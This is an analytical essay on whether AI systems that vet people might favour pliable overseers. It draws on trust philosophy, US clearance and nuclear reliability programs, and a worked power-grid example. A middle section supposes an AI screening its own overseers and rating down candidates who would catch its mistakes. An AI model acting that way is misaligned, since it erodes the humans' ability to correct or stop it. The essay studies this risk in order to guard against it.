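# Personnel Vetting by AI and the Risk of Selecting Pliable Overseers

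## The question, and what vetting is supposed to find

Personnel vetting means investigating a person to decide whether to trust them with a post or with access to something sensitive. Governments vet the people who handle state secrets, guard nuclear weapons or take high office, and many private employers vet candidates less thoroughly. Investigators look into a candidate's past, ask other people about them, and try to predict how they will behave once they have the job and nobody is supervising them.

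AI systems help to sort job applicants, and governments have begun to use automated tools in parts of their own vetting. AI systems also do work with serious consequences, in hospitals and courts for example, where a person, the overseer, usually has the authority to check, correct or stop them. The term covers both kinds of overseer that Laux (2023) distinguishes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*: those who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as a judge who reads a computed risk score before ruling, and those who inspect the logs afterwards and reverse what went wrong.

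Suppose an AI system with important duties helps choose the people who may correct or stop it, and it follows its instructions to find trustworthy candidates. The worry is that it might give the highest ratings to candidates who defer to it, even if nobody, including the AI, intends this. Whether the worry is sound depends partly on how selection works and partly on what "trustworthy" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

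### Why anyone would hand over the task

Overseeing an AI system takes more than one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in which a radiologist corrects individual AI-generated reports, a clinical safety officer watches for slow changes in the software's accuracy, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. Each additional system adds similar posts. Each post attracts applicants, and investigating each applicant properly takes up an investigator's time, whereas software reads a file in seconds. Speed matters because, while a post is empty, the organisation must either run its system unwatched or leave it idle.

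A single model with one set of instructions should also apply a more consistent standard than human investigators, who can reach opposite conclusions about the same unpaid debt. But any bias the model has would then affect every file.

The fear of infiltration may matter more than any of this. A hostile intelligence service or a criminal group would want an overseer's post because whoever holds it can switch off a safeguard, or let through something that a conscientious person would have stopped. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), a lecture on trust and audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill explained that untrustworthy people are hard to find because they have to hide what they are. A false promise that anyone can see through fails at once. An AI that compares thousands of records might notice an invented employer that a tired investigator would miss. An organisation that suspects its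 own investigators of taking bribes may prefer software for that reason alone.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also points out the irony that organisations bring in AI to get better decisions than human experts make, and then put the same fallible experts in charge of checking it. Someone who takes that fallibility seriously will want to choose the experts more carefully, and may well conclude that another AI is the best tool for choosing them.

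### What exists and what does not

A screening AI is an AI system that scores, ranks or filters candidates, whoever makes the final decision. The definition includes systems that only produce a shortlist, because a committee that picks freely from five candidates has had no say about the five hundred applicants the software removed. Screening AIs could play a part in three situations, and the quality of the evidence varies between them.

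In the most ordinary case, an AI screens people who will oversee something other than AI, such as a bank's accounts, a prison wing or a store of classified documents. This already happens, and hiring is a common enough use of AI that Gaube and colleagues made it one of four test cases for their oversight framework, alongside air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The people the software selects will have no particular power over it, and the dangers are the familiar ones of bias and error.

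An AI can also screen people who will oversee AI in general. A recruitment model might shortlist applicants for a regulator's AI unit, or for the radiologist's post in the hospital above. This requires only a standard hiring tool and a vacancy of this kind. Both are common, so it has very likely happened, though that is an inference. If the model tended to rate people who speak well of automation as more sensible than people who complain about it, it would gradually shift a whole profession towards people who favour automation, without any single appointment looking odd.

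In the remaining case, which nobody has documented, an AI screens its own overseers. An organisation could set this up on purpose, on the theory that the system is best placed to identify what its reviewers have to deal with. It could also do so by accident, if it uses the same model for its operations and in its personnel office. If one model judges both what a sound recommendation looks like and what a sensible reviewer looks like, its mistakes about the first may well match its mistakes about the second. The model could then rate a candidate who would have caught one of its errors as having poor judgment. This could happen even if the AI does not want anything, and whether two copies of one model count as "the same AI" hardly matters.

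### Five qualities that are easy to confuse

The law has so far given little guidance on what an overseer should be like. Laux observed that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act called for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but did not specify which qualifications would show this. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) similarly complain that AI laws and guidelines in general call for effective oversight without treating it as an ability that people can learn. They see judging when to rely on the technology and when to resist it as a central part of that ability.

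In everyday speech, "trustworthy" covers several different qualities. A person is trustworthy when they are disposed and able to do what someone relies on them to do, so trustworthiness depends on the task and on who is relying on them. Reliability is narrower and means performing an assigned duty consistently and safely. A night guard who makes every round on time and handles his weapon with care is reliable, whatever he thinks of his employer. Loyalty means putting the interests of a particular person, party or institution first, and it can conflict with reliability, as when the same guard skips a round to cover for a friend.

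Deference is adopting another's judgment in place of one's own. It is warranted when the other is known to be more reliable on the matter in question, as when passengers defer to pilots. Pliability in an overseer is the readiness to approve what the AI recommends even when the overseer's own evidence shows it to be wrong. Unlike someone who defers, a pliable overseer may have reached their own judgment, with evidence to support it, and still approve a recommendation that contradicts it.

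Pliability is also different from loyalty. A pliable overseer may feel no attachment to the AI or the company that built it, and may give in only because they dislike arguments or want to finish work for the day.

### Trustworthy to whom?

Most philosophers who write about trust think that the sentence "She is trustworthy" leaves something out, though it looks like a description of one person, like "She is tall."

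Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that moral philosophy had hardly touched trust. As a first approximation, she defined it as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. In her formula, A trusts B with valued thing C, which puts C within B's reach. A also gives B some discretion, because A can seldom foresee all that looking after C will involve, but that discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. An overseer who used his veto over unsafe recommendations to force through his own design would fail in the same way.

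Discretion matters even in jobs that seem to need none. A reader of Baier's article objected that a child sent to post a letter has nothing to decide. Baier answered that the authorities in Washington seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day, and a child who finds one sealed must have the sense to bring the letter home. Approving a good AI's recommendations can be similar. A person might do it out of habit for a year without harm, but the job exists for the day when routine approval would be a mistake.

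Baier wrote mainly about the person who trusts. Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, defines trustworthiness in the person who is trusted. B is trustworthy with respect to A in a domain D if and only if B is competent in D and would take the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason for action. Trustworthiness is therefore relative to the person trusting. Two people can count on B for incompatible things, and B may then have to be untrustworthy to one in order to be trustworthy to the other. According to *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones concluded from this that trustworthiness cannot be a virtue, since nobody can have a duty to show a vice.

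Katherine Hawley's *How to be trustworthy* defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Baier had based it on goodwill, but on Hawley's account motive doesn't matter. That makes the account convenient for public posts, because a vetting officer can find a post's commitments in the job description. Competence still matters, since Hawley holds that people should not take on commitments they lack the competence to meet. But the question of who is relying on whom is still hard to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Andrew Kirton's example of an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while he and other enlisted men struggled in the water, and he trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They did their duty, and he felt betrayed. The rescuers were fully trustworthy from the navy's point of view,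 but the sailor was relying on them to do something else.

When O'Neill mentioned that she was to speak about what makes a good auditor, her companions joked that for a manager it is one who "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away", and for a shareholder it is one who is fast and cheap and never misses a fraud, except perhaps a profitable one. An AI system with a plan to complete is in the manager's position, because its work goes more smoothly if the auditor signs.

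An AI can take the place of A here even if, as is perhaps the case, no AI can trust anyone in Baier's sense or be let down rather than merely obstructed. Jones contrasts her own account with "thin" ones, such as the sociologist Diego Gambetta's, on which calling someone trustworthy means that they are likely enough to do something that benefits us, or at least does us no harm, whether out of fear, vanity or virtue. Jones rejects the thin notion because it lumps together people who have nothing else in common. Yet it is close to what a scoring system produces, which is a probability that a given person will behave as wanted. Somebody, or something in the training data, has to settle whose wants count. If the score predicts smooth cooperation with the system, people who never obstruct the system will score well, and their scores may still appear under the heading "trustworthy".

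### Four candidates and one bad recommendation

Suppose an AI with an excellent record plans maintenance for a regional power grid. It recommends postponing the replacement of a large transformer for six months because a laboratory test of the transformer's oil came back clean, but the attached lab report has the serial number of a different transformer. Four people have applied for the job of approving or rejecting such recommendations. All four are punctual and sober, and a background investigation found nothing against any of them.

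Hale always agrees. He has the knowledge the job requires but does nothing with it. He reads the sheet, notices the serial number, supposes the AI must have some reason, and approves.

Brandt rejects every recommendation. She is right to reject this one, but the serial number is not her reason. Yesterday she rejected a sound recommendation to shut down an overheating line. Her rejections don't help anyone tell which recommendations are bad, and before long the engineers will look for ways around her.

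Osei has approved most of the AI's recommendations over the past month because she has looked at its record and knows it plans maintenance better than she could. She still opens the attachments. She sees the wrong serial number, rejects the recommendation and asks for the right test.

Pryce has worked at the utility for twenty years. He wants the grid to be safe, and he would never take a bribe or leak a document. But he has never learned to read an oil test or check one against an equipment register, so when he sees a page of figures under a laboratory's letterhead, he approves it.

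According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. All four candidates have the same two buttons, and they do not differ in causal power or self-control. Pryce lacks the knowledge. Hale and Brandt lack the intentions, because the role calls for someone who means to reduce risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake, and a fixed habit of approving or refusing does not meet that requirement. Only Osei meets all four conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says that effective oversight must have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes rather than be a symbolic gesture. Hale's and Pryce's signatures are both symbolic gestures, though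 Pryce does not know that his is.

Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. By that standard, Hale is answerable for the transformer in a way that Pryce is not, because Hale knew. Pryce is answerable for having earlier accepted a commitment he could not meet, which Hawley's account explains better.

Jones's question applies to each of the four candidates. The households on the grid count on the overseer to stop bad decisions, so to them Osei is the trustworthy one. A software supplier that loses money whenever a recommendation stalls can count on Hale. Managers who chiefly fear leaks and scandal can reasonably count on Pryce, because he is all they could ask for in that domain. An opponent of automation who wants the project to fail will find Brandt perfectly dependable. Each of the four would be the first choice of someone looking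 for a trustworthy candidate.

One objection to vetting is that it treats pliability as a fixed trait, when the workplace may produce much of it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe a subtler effect: overseers who must justify each override in writing may accept an output they would otherwise have changed, because they doubt they could explain themselves well enough. Osei might become more like Hale if she faced both pressures. This is a good objection, and it limits what any vetting, human or automated, can achieve. Selection still matters, because people presumably differ in how far the same pressure moves them, and an employer who hires Hale starts with an overseer who is already pliable.

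### When following the AI is right

Osei and Hale both agree with the AI nearly all the time, and on an ordinary day an observer could not tell them apart. They differ in a small number of cases.

Suppose the laboratory had tested the right transformer but contaminated the sample, so that the sheet looked perfect even though the result was false. Osei would have approved and been wrong, but it would be unfair to call her pliable, because nothing in front of her suggested a problem. An overseer of a reliable system will make mistakes like this, and she would probably make more of them if she trusted her own hunches instead.

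The harder cases are those where the overseer has some evidence against the recommendation and the AI has a strong record. Contrary evidence does not always justify a rejection. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI is wrong in 100 of every 10,000 recommendations. Osei notices an unusual moisture reading that turns up in half of the wrong recommendations and one per cent of the correct ones. Among the 10,000, 50 wrong recommendations and 99 correct ones will show such a reading. The reading is a real warning sign, because it raises the chance of a mistake from one per cent to about a third (50 in 149), but the AI is still more likely to be right than wrong.

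With these numbers, she should reject the recommendation if accepting a bad one would do more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is surely true for a transformer, but for a choice between two brands of cable tie she should probably accept it. The wrong serial number is much stronger evidence of a mistake, because hardly any correct recommendation rests on another machine's test. If only one of the 9,900 correct recommendations did, against the same 50 wrong ones, the chance of a mistake would be 50 in 51. In the definition of pliability, "evidence that shows the AI to be wrong" means evidence like this rather than a passing doubt, because it has to be strong enough to outweigh the AI's record.

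Warranted deference can also turn into automation bias, which Sterz and colleagues discuss. This is the habit of using a machine's answer as a substitute for looking. It develops most easily with systems that work well, because people can reasonably turn their attention elsewhere. After a long run without bad consequences, it can harden into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". If Osei stopped opening the attachments, she would no longer have any evidence of her own. She would not have become pliable in the strict sense, because she would never knowingly approve a mistake, but the transformer would still fail.

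### Catch rate and false-override rate

Two rates describe how an overseer behaves across many recommendations. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects, and the false-override rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the overseer rejects. Neither rate changes merely because the AI makes more or fewer mistakes. The share of all cases in which the overseer's verdict was right is a poor guide because it does change with the AI's error rate. If the AI is nearly always right, a person who approves everything will be nearly always right too.

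| Candidate | Can judge the case | Uses that ability | Catch rate | False-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | yes | no | zero | zero |
| Brandt | yes | no | 100% | 100% |
| Osei | yes | yes | high | low |
| Pryce | no | cannot | near zero | near zero |

Hale and Pryce look almost identical in the last two columns, although Hale sees the errors and ignores them, while Pryce doesn't see them at all. The difference matters for what an employer should do next. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who practise on system errors during training get better at spotting them later. That could help Pryce a good deal, but Hale already spots them.

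The two rates come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who have to find inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell bad outputs from good ones and their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they object. A person who lowers the criterion will catch more errors but also reject more sound work. To catch more errors without rejecting more sound work, they have to get better at telling the two apart. Hale and Brandt have set the criterion at its two extremes, where skill makes no difference.

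Brandt's extreme may not be the safer one, because an overseer who catches more errors can also reject much more good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports experiments in which language models, not people, acted as overseers. When the overseeing model was given a detailed record of the steps another model had taken, its catch rate rose from 98.6% to 100% and its false-override rate from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 more errors caught and 105 more pieces of good work sent back. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. A utility might accept that for a transformer that supplies a hospital, at least until so much work was rejected that its engineers stopped reading the objections.

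## How security clearances and nuclear reliability programs work

Governments vet people using indirect evidence, without measuring anyone's catch rate. The United States publishes many of its rules for gathering and weighing that evidence, both for security clearances, which people need to see classified information, and for the stricter programs that cover work with nuclear weapons.

### Six steps to a clearance

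Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, an applicants' guide from the research organisation RAND by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes up to six steps, starting with sponsorship. An employer offers someone a job on condition that they pass the vetting, and a federal agency sponsors them for a clearance at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level, depending on how much damage a leak could do.

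The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints. In the initial screening, the agency checks the answers against credit, citizenship, financial and police databases. Some agencies let the applicant start work at this point on an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time.

The next step is the background investigation. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 per cent of these. An investigator verifies the questionnaire, collects records and, for the more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The applicant's interview covers their answers and any gaps or contradictions. An adjudicator, rather than the investigator, then reads the finished file and decides whether the applicant is eligible. Adjudicators are trained officials at the hiring or sponsoring agency.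 Some agencies also require a medical or psychological examination, or a polygraph test, whose accuracy scientists dispute.

People who pass go into continuous vetting, in which software regularly checks databases for signs of trouble such as an arrest, a suspicious payment or a falling credit score. They must also report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others. Continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigations, which took place every five to ten years. DCSA withdrew these at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which tracks the reform of federal vetting.

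Even a person with a clearance may see a particular secret only if their duties require it. Officials call this requirement the "need to know".

Each step yields a different kind of evidence. The questionnaire tests candour, because investigators can compare applicants' answers with records. Databases reveal debts and arrests. Interviews reveal foreign ties and past conduct, to the extent that friends and former managers remember them and choose to talk. No step tests whether the applicant would object when a superior is wrong. All four candidates for the power-grid job, including Hale, who approves everything, could pass all six steps.

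### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators judge every file by the same criteria. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), often known as SEAD 4, list them under thirteen headings. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who sets vetting policy for national security posts.) The headings fall roughly into three groups.

| Subject | Guidelines | Examples of a concern |
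|---|---|---|
| Ties and loyalties | Allegiance to the United States; foreign influence; foreign preference; outside activities | Support for sabotage or terrorism; property abroad; unreported work for a foreign organisation |
| Honesty and respect for rules | Personal conduct; criminal conduct; handling protected information; use of information technology | Lies on the questionnaire; a pattern of offences; classified files on a private device |
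| Self-control and exposure to pressure | Sexual behavior; financial considerations; alcohol consumption; drug involvement and substance misuse; psychological conditions | Conduct that invites blackmail; unpaid debts; drinking at work; refusal of prescribed treatment |

Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it. For example, an applicant who can't pay their bills may lack self-control or feel tempted to sell secrets. The concern is smaller if the debt came from a medical emergency or a lost job and the applicant is paying it off. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, since it may come from crime or espionage. Hiding a debt from investigators can be more damaging than owing the money, because refusing to give full and frank answers normally ends in rejection.

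Under the "whole person" rule, adjudicators have to weigh all of this together, both favourable and unfavourable. The factors include how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and whether it is likely to happen again. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) stresses that no single issue automatically disqualifies an applicant, though SEAD 4 allows one serious concern to be enough.

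If any doubt about an applicant remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security, which in practice means refusing the clearance. This makes sense for protecting secrets, because one spy can do more damage than many vacant posts. But it also means that unclear files count against people, and some files are unclear because the applicant has had an unusual career. Suppose an engineer reported a falsified safety test and then lost her job. Her former manager tells the investigator that she was disruptive, while a colleague says she was right. SEAD 4 lists disruptive behaviour among the things an adjudicator may consider. A careful adjudicator would find out what the quarrel was about, but one who could not establish the facts would have a reason to refuse her clearance.

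The guidelines do not penalise principled disagreement, and they include strength of character and sound judgment among the qualities to look for. A good reference could credit the engineer with both. But none of the thirteen headings calls for evidence that an applicant will challenge a superior, while "unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations" is listed as a concern. The omission is understandable because a clearance exists mainly to protect secrets, but it becomes a problem if someone treats a clearance as proof that a person will make a good overseer.

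### Judging belief: the loyalty programs of 1947 and 1953

SEAD 4 states that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only signs of its absence. American officials had earlier searched much more aggressively for such signs. President Harry Truman's Executive Order 9835 of March 1947 required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering the civilian service of the executive branch, and the FBI checked the names of people who already worked there. The law already barred members of organisations that advocated overthrowing the government from federal jobs. The new program shifted the focus from what employees had done to what they believed and whom they knew. Evidence of disloyalty now included membership of, or even "sympathetic association" with, any group the Attorney General listed as subversive.

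Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff for the federal employment service, lost her job under this program on the word of informants whose names she never learned. At her hearing, an official asked whether she had written to the Red Cross to object to its separation of blood from Black and white donors. A loyal employee could have had many reasons to object, but because many Communists opposed segregation, a board looking for Communists could treat her opinion as a clue. An appeals court upheld her dismissal in 1950, and an evenly divided Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1951.

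President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the program in 1953 with Executive Order 10450. It kept belief and association as grounds for dismissal and added drinking, drug addiction, dishonesty and "sexual perversion". Agencies used the last ground to force out thousands of gay and lesbian employees. The order also required that employing someone be "clearly consistent" with national security, so officials no longer had to find that a person was disloyal.

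Parts of this survive in current policy. The Security Executive Agent cites the 1953 order among its legal authorities and keeps the phrase "clearly consistent", although SEAD 4 forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation. "Association or sympathy" can still count against an applicant, but only when it involves people who commit or attempt acts such as espionage and terrorism, or who promote force or illegal means for certain political ends. This is much narrower than the 1947 list. Bailey's case illustrates why loyalty is hard to test. Officials cannot observe it, so they look for opinions that disloyal people tend to hold, and some of those opinions are ordinary disagreements with authority.

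### Reliability programs for nuclear work

Someone who keeps secrets may still be dangerous near a nuclear warhead if they drink, take drugs or have a breakdown. The Department of Defense therefore runs a Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. In an older directive on the program, the department calls for the "highest possible standards of individual reliability".

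A certifying official, usually a senior commander or someone the commander appoints, decides who may enter the program and who must leave. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes the screening as a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a personnel file review and an interview that explains the program. Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, thought the medical evaluation was too weak. At the time a physician did not have to examine every candidate or know what work the candidate would do, and nobody used standardised psychological tests.

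Supervisors and coworkers monitor certified people throughout their service and are supposed to report anything odd. People in the program must also report on themselves. Citizendium's encyclopedia article *Personnel Reliability Program* explains that prescription medicine that might cloud someone's judgment can be enough to have them temporarily removed. The certifying official can also decertify a person permanently.

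The Energy Department, whose laboratories and factories design and build the warheads, has a similar scheme called the Human Reliability Program. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, describes the two as closely related. Members of the Energy Department's program need a high-level clearance, for which the department applies SEAD 4, and must recertify every year. The annual review combines a supervisor's report, a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation, a check by management and a review of the person's security file. Members take random drug and alcohol tests and must report worrying behaviour in colleagues. A supervisor with a safety concern can take someone off the work immediately, and a certifying official then decides whether to restore or revoke the certification. The member can contest a revocation.

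Abrams lists six grounds for removal from the Pentagon's program: alcohol abuse, drug abuse, negligence, serious offences or contempt for law and authority, aberrant behaviour, and poor attitude or lack of motivation. He also compiled the Pentagon's annual figures from 1975 to 1990.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
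| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Abrams thinks the program shrank mainly because the military had fewer weapons in fewer places, and that the share of people removed fell mainly because of the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that began in 1981. Drug abuse still accounted for 30 per cent of all removals over the sixteen years.

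A high number of removals might mean careful monitoring or careless initial screening, so these figures can support opposite conclusions. In 1985, Abrams pointed to the roughly 5,000 removals a year and reasoned that thousands of people with similar problems must still be on duty. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with the program, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported. Abrams's data also did not support his inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving at any one time in 1990. That figure is the number of people commanders removed during the year, including some whose only fault was a bad attitude.

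About 15 per cent of removals fell under "poor attitude or lack of motivation", and another 16 per cent under the heading that combines serious offences with contempt for authority. Commanders presumably used the attitude category mostly for lazy or careless people, but it could also cover someone who asks too many awkward questions, and the statistics don't distinguish these cases.

### When colleagues do not report

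Both programs rely heavily on people reporting one another. Abrams describes four violent incidents in about a year involving men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held PRP certification. In January 1989 a young Marine shot himself while on guard duty. For weeks he had talked of suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. He would have lost his certification if anyone had reported this. A year later a fire-control technician, whose job was to help launch a submarine's missiles, killed three people and then himself. Navy investigators later learned that other people had known about his heavy drinking, unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but his superiors had heard none of it.

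Silence about misconduct was more widespread at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In January 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug use found that launch officers had been texting each other answers to a monthly proficiency test. The Air Force at first suspended 34 officers for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it. By the end of the month the number had reached 92, about half of the base's launch crews. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders.

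The officers who cheated on a test at Malmstrom had all passed the screening for nuclear duty. According to Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, they did not need to cheat to pass. They wanted perfect scores because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. The Air Force had learned little from the certification process about how an officer would behave when a whole unit was breaking a rule. Malmstrom lacked someone willing to annoy their friends and superiors by reporting the cheating, and neither the medical review nor the background investigation tested for that willingness.

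### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering was training to be a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had flown rescue helicopters into combat in Vietnam, hoped to spend his whole career in the Air Force and expected a promotion to lieutenant colonel. He told Radiolab (2017) that his class was very small and covered the mechanics of a launch, the chain of command and the safeguards.

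When a launch order arrives, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. If the codes match, they turn their keys together. This procedure confirms that the order came from the proper authority and prevents an impostor or a lone crew member from starting a war, but it does not assess the president's state of mind. Hering wanted to know how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president, at a time when Richard Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, Hering asked his teacher after class, out of earshot of the others. He assumed that some safeguard existed and that someone could tell him about it.

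The Air Force took Hering out of the class. He asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed to a board of inquiry, arguing that his oath obliged him to carry out lawful orders, so he had to have a way to know whether an order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this went beyond his need to know. Hering said that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". In January 1975 the board recommended his discharge, and he left the service that year.

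The journalist Ron Rosenbaum tells the story in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). He found that Hering had become a long-distance truck driver and later a Salvation Army counsellor, and had volunteered on a suicide hotline. Hering told him, "I thought my actions were proper, but felt shame." Hering said he would ask the question again, but he also wondered whether he had been a good match for the job.

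Rosenbaum admires Hering, and he exaggerates when he claims that the Air Force defined a reliable officer as one who would kill millions with no questions asked. Nothing in the published grounds for decertification goes that far. Accounts of what Hering said also differ. General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command from 1974, maintained that Hering had always put conditions on his willingness to launch. Hering insisted that he had always been ready to follow the order, though his conscience would be troubled if nobody could tell him what checks there were on the president.

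### The case for officers who do not hesitate

The Air Force had serious reasons. A launch officer underground has a few minutes and almost no information, so his opinion about whether a war is justified would be close to a guess. Deterrence also depends on the enemy expecting a valid order to lead to a launch. An enemy that believed half the crews would stop to think might be more willing to attack.

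The safeguards also exist to keep officers from acting on their own judgment, whether that means launching without orders or refusing to launch. Slate describes another launch officer of the period, Bruce Blair, who worked out how to fire all the missiles under his charge without permission. A service that encouraged its officers to follow their own view of what the nation needed would have to worry about people like Blair too. In a democracy, there is a good argument for leaving the decision to an elected president.

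For these reasons, "reliable" in the missile force means that an officer carries out any properly authenticated order. This is a reasonable standard for people whose job is to carry out orders if somebody else checks whether the orders are sane, but nobody had that job. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, as the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) said when he opened a hearing on that authority, and nobody can revoke the order after it has gone out and crews have verified it. In Nixon's last months, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. If the report is true, he shared Hering's worry and tried to improvise a safeguard.

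The Air Force may well have been right to keep Hering away from the launch keys, and Hering may well have been right that the system lacked a check. The danger comes from applying a standard for launch officers to people whose job is to check decisions, because it can select overseers who, like Hale, treat every properly authenticated recommendation as settled.

### Captain Tilley and the duty to confess doubts

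A later case separated the question of whether an officer should have a launch key from the question of whether he should have a career, which Hering's case had combined. In 1980 the Air Force assigned Captain Larry Tilley, who had an excellent record, to missile duty against his wishes. In training in January 1981, he said that he had a moral objection to using nuclear weapons offensively. He then learned at a briefing that an unprovoked first strike would be against American policy, and told an officer that he could "turn the key" on a valid order. His superiors decertified him anyway because they assumed that he would insist on knowing the circumstances of a launch, though none of the reports of his interviews contained such a demand. The Air Force discharged him that November.

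The U.S. Claims Court (1989) ruled that Tilley's discharge was unlawful, though it fully accepted the Air Force's view of launch duty. In a footnote, the judge wrote that a missile silo had no room for "wavering or hesitation" and left it to the Air Force to decide who was fit to serve there. But the reliability regulations required officers to tell their superiors about anything that might affect their performance, and barred punishment for disqualification alone. Tilley had obeyed that rule, and the Air Force ended his career for what he disclosed. The court reasoned that if officers could expect such treatment, none who wanted to stay in the service would admit to a moral doubt.

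An Air Force official defended the discharge by pointing out that the service had discharged 49 missile officers on similar moral grounds from fiscal 1979 to 1985. Over roughly the same period, commanders in all the services removed about 33,600 people from the reliability program, according to figures that Abrams collected. The comparison is rough, because the 49 were discharges from one service, but moral objectors were clearly a tiny minority of the people who left nuclear duty. Perhaps few officers had doubts, or, as the court's reasoning suggests, officers with doubts had learned to keep them private. If they had, punishing disclosure would have made the force look more uniform and left commanders knowing less about it.

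### Where AI is already at work

Software has run the database checks in continuous vetting for years, and AI is now entering other parts of the process. In its June 2026 strategic plan, DCSA (2026) promised that "people will own every trust decision" while technology speeds up the work. It also wants at least ten AI pilot projects in regular use by early 2027. The plan requires these projects to deliver measurable savings in cost or time but sets no target for their accuracy.

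The same month, Mark Nehmer, a head of analytics and innovation at DCSA, told a conference that AI could shorten parts of the vetting process from months to hours, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. He described AI making "little tiny decisions" and then giving a human analyst a package of evidence to support a conclusion. He did not name the systems or list the decisions. They might be as simple as whether two records belong to the same person, or might extend to which of a candidate's former colleagues to interview.

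Some of these small decisions could matter a great deal, because an adjudicator can only weigh what is in the file. Suppose the software summarises the case of the engineer who reported a falsified safety test, and keeps the manager's complaint but leaves out the colleague's explanation. A human adjudicator will still make the final decision in good faith, but from a file that makes the engineer look like a disruptive employee. DCSA has not made public how much of this selecting its tools do, so it is unclear whether they count as a screening AI.

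The promise that people will own every trust decision may not hold in some cases. The Performance Accountability Council reports that 39 of a planned 68 agencies use eVetting, a service that "automates the adjudication of less complex cases" and saves the labour of a manual review. The council does not call the service AI, and it may simply apply fixed rules to clean files. Even so, letting software adjudicate the easy cases seems to conflict with the promise, unless an official signs off on the results or the promise covers only some kinds of case.

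DCSA has been more specific about lie detection. Declassified slides and earlier official statements had indicated that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from people's words, voices and faces. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that, when asked about this at the end of September, DCSA said its current research on modernising the polygraph does not include generative AI or large language models, or analyse voices, facial expressions or "micro-expressions". The agency said it will keep watching those technologies in case they become useful. Its statement did not mention another kind of model in the slides, which searches speech and writing for signs of deception, so it is unclear whether that work continues.

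Federal agencies also use automated checks on people outside government. An inspector general found that the Pentagon had two staff members to oversee the vetting of 27,000 research awards for ties to foreign adversaries. In April, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had since said computers would screen the academics it funds, some of whom are AI experts. By October, the Transportation Department was using AI to look for similar ties among applicants for its research grants, according to *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026).

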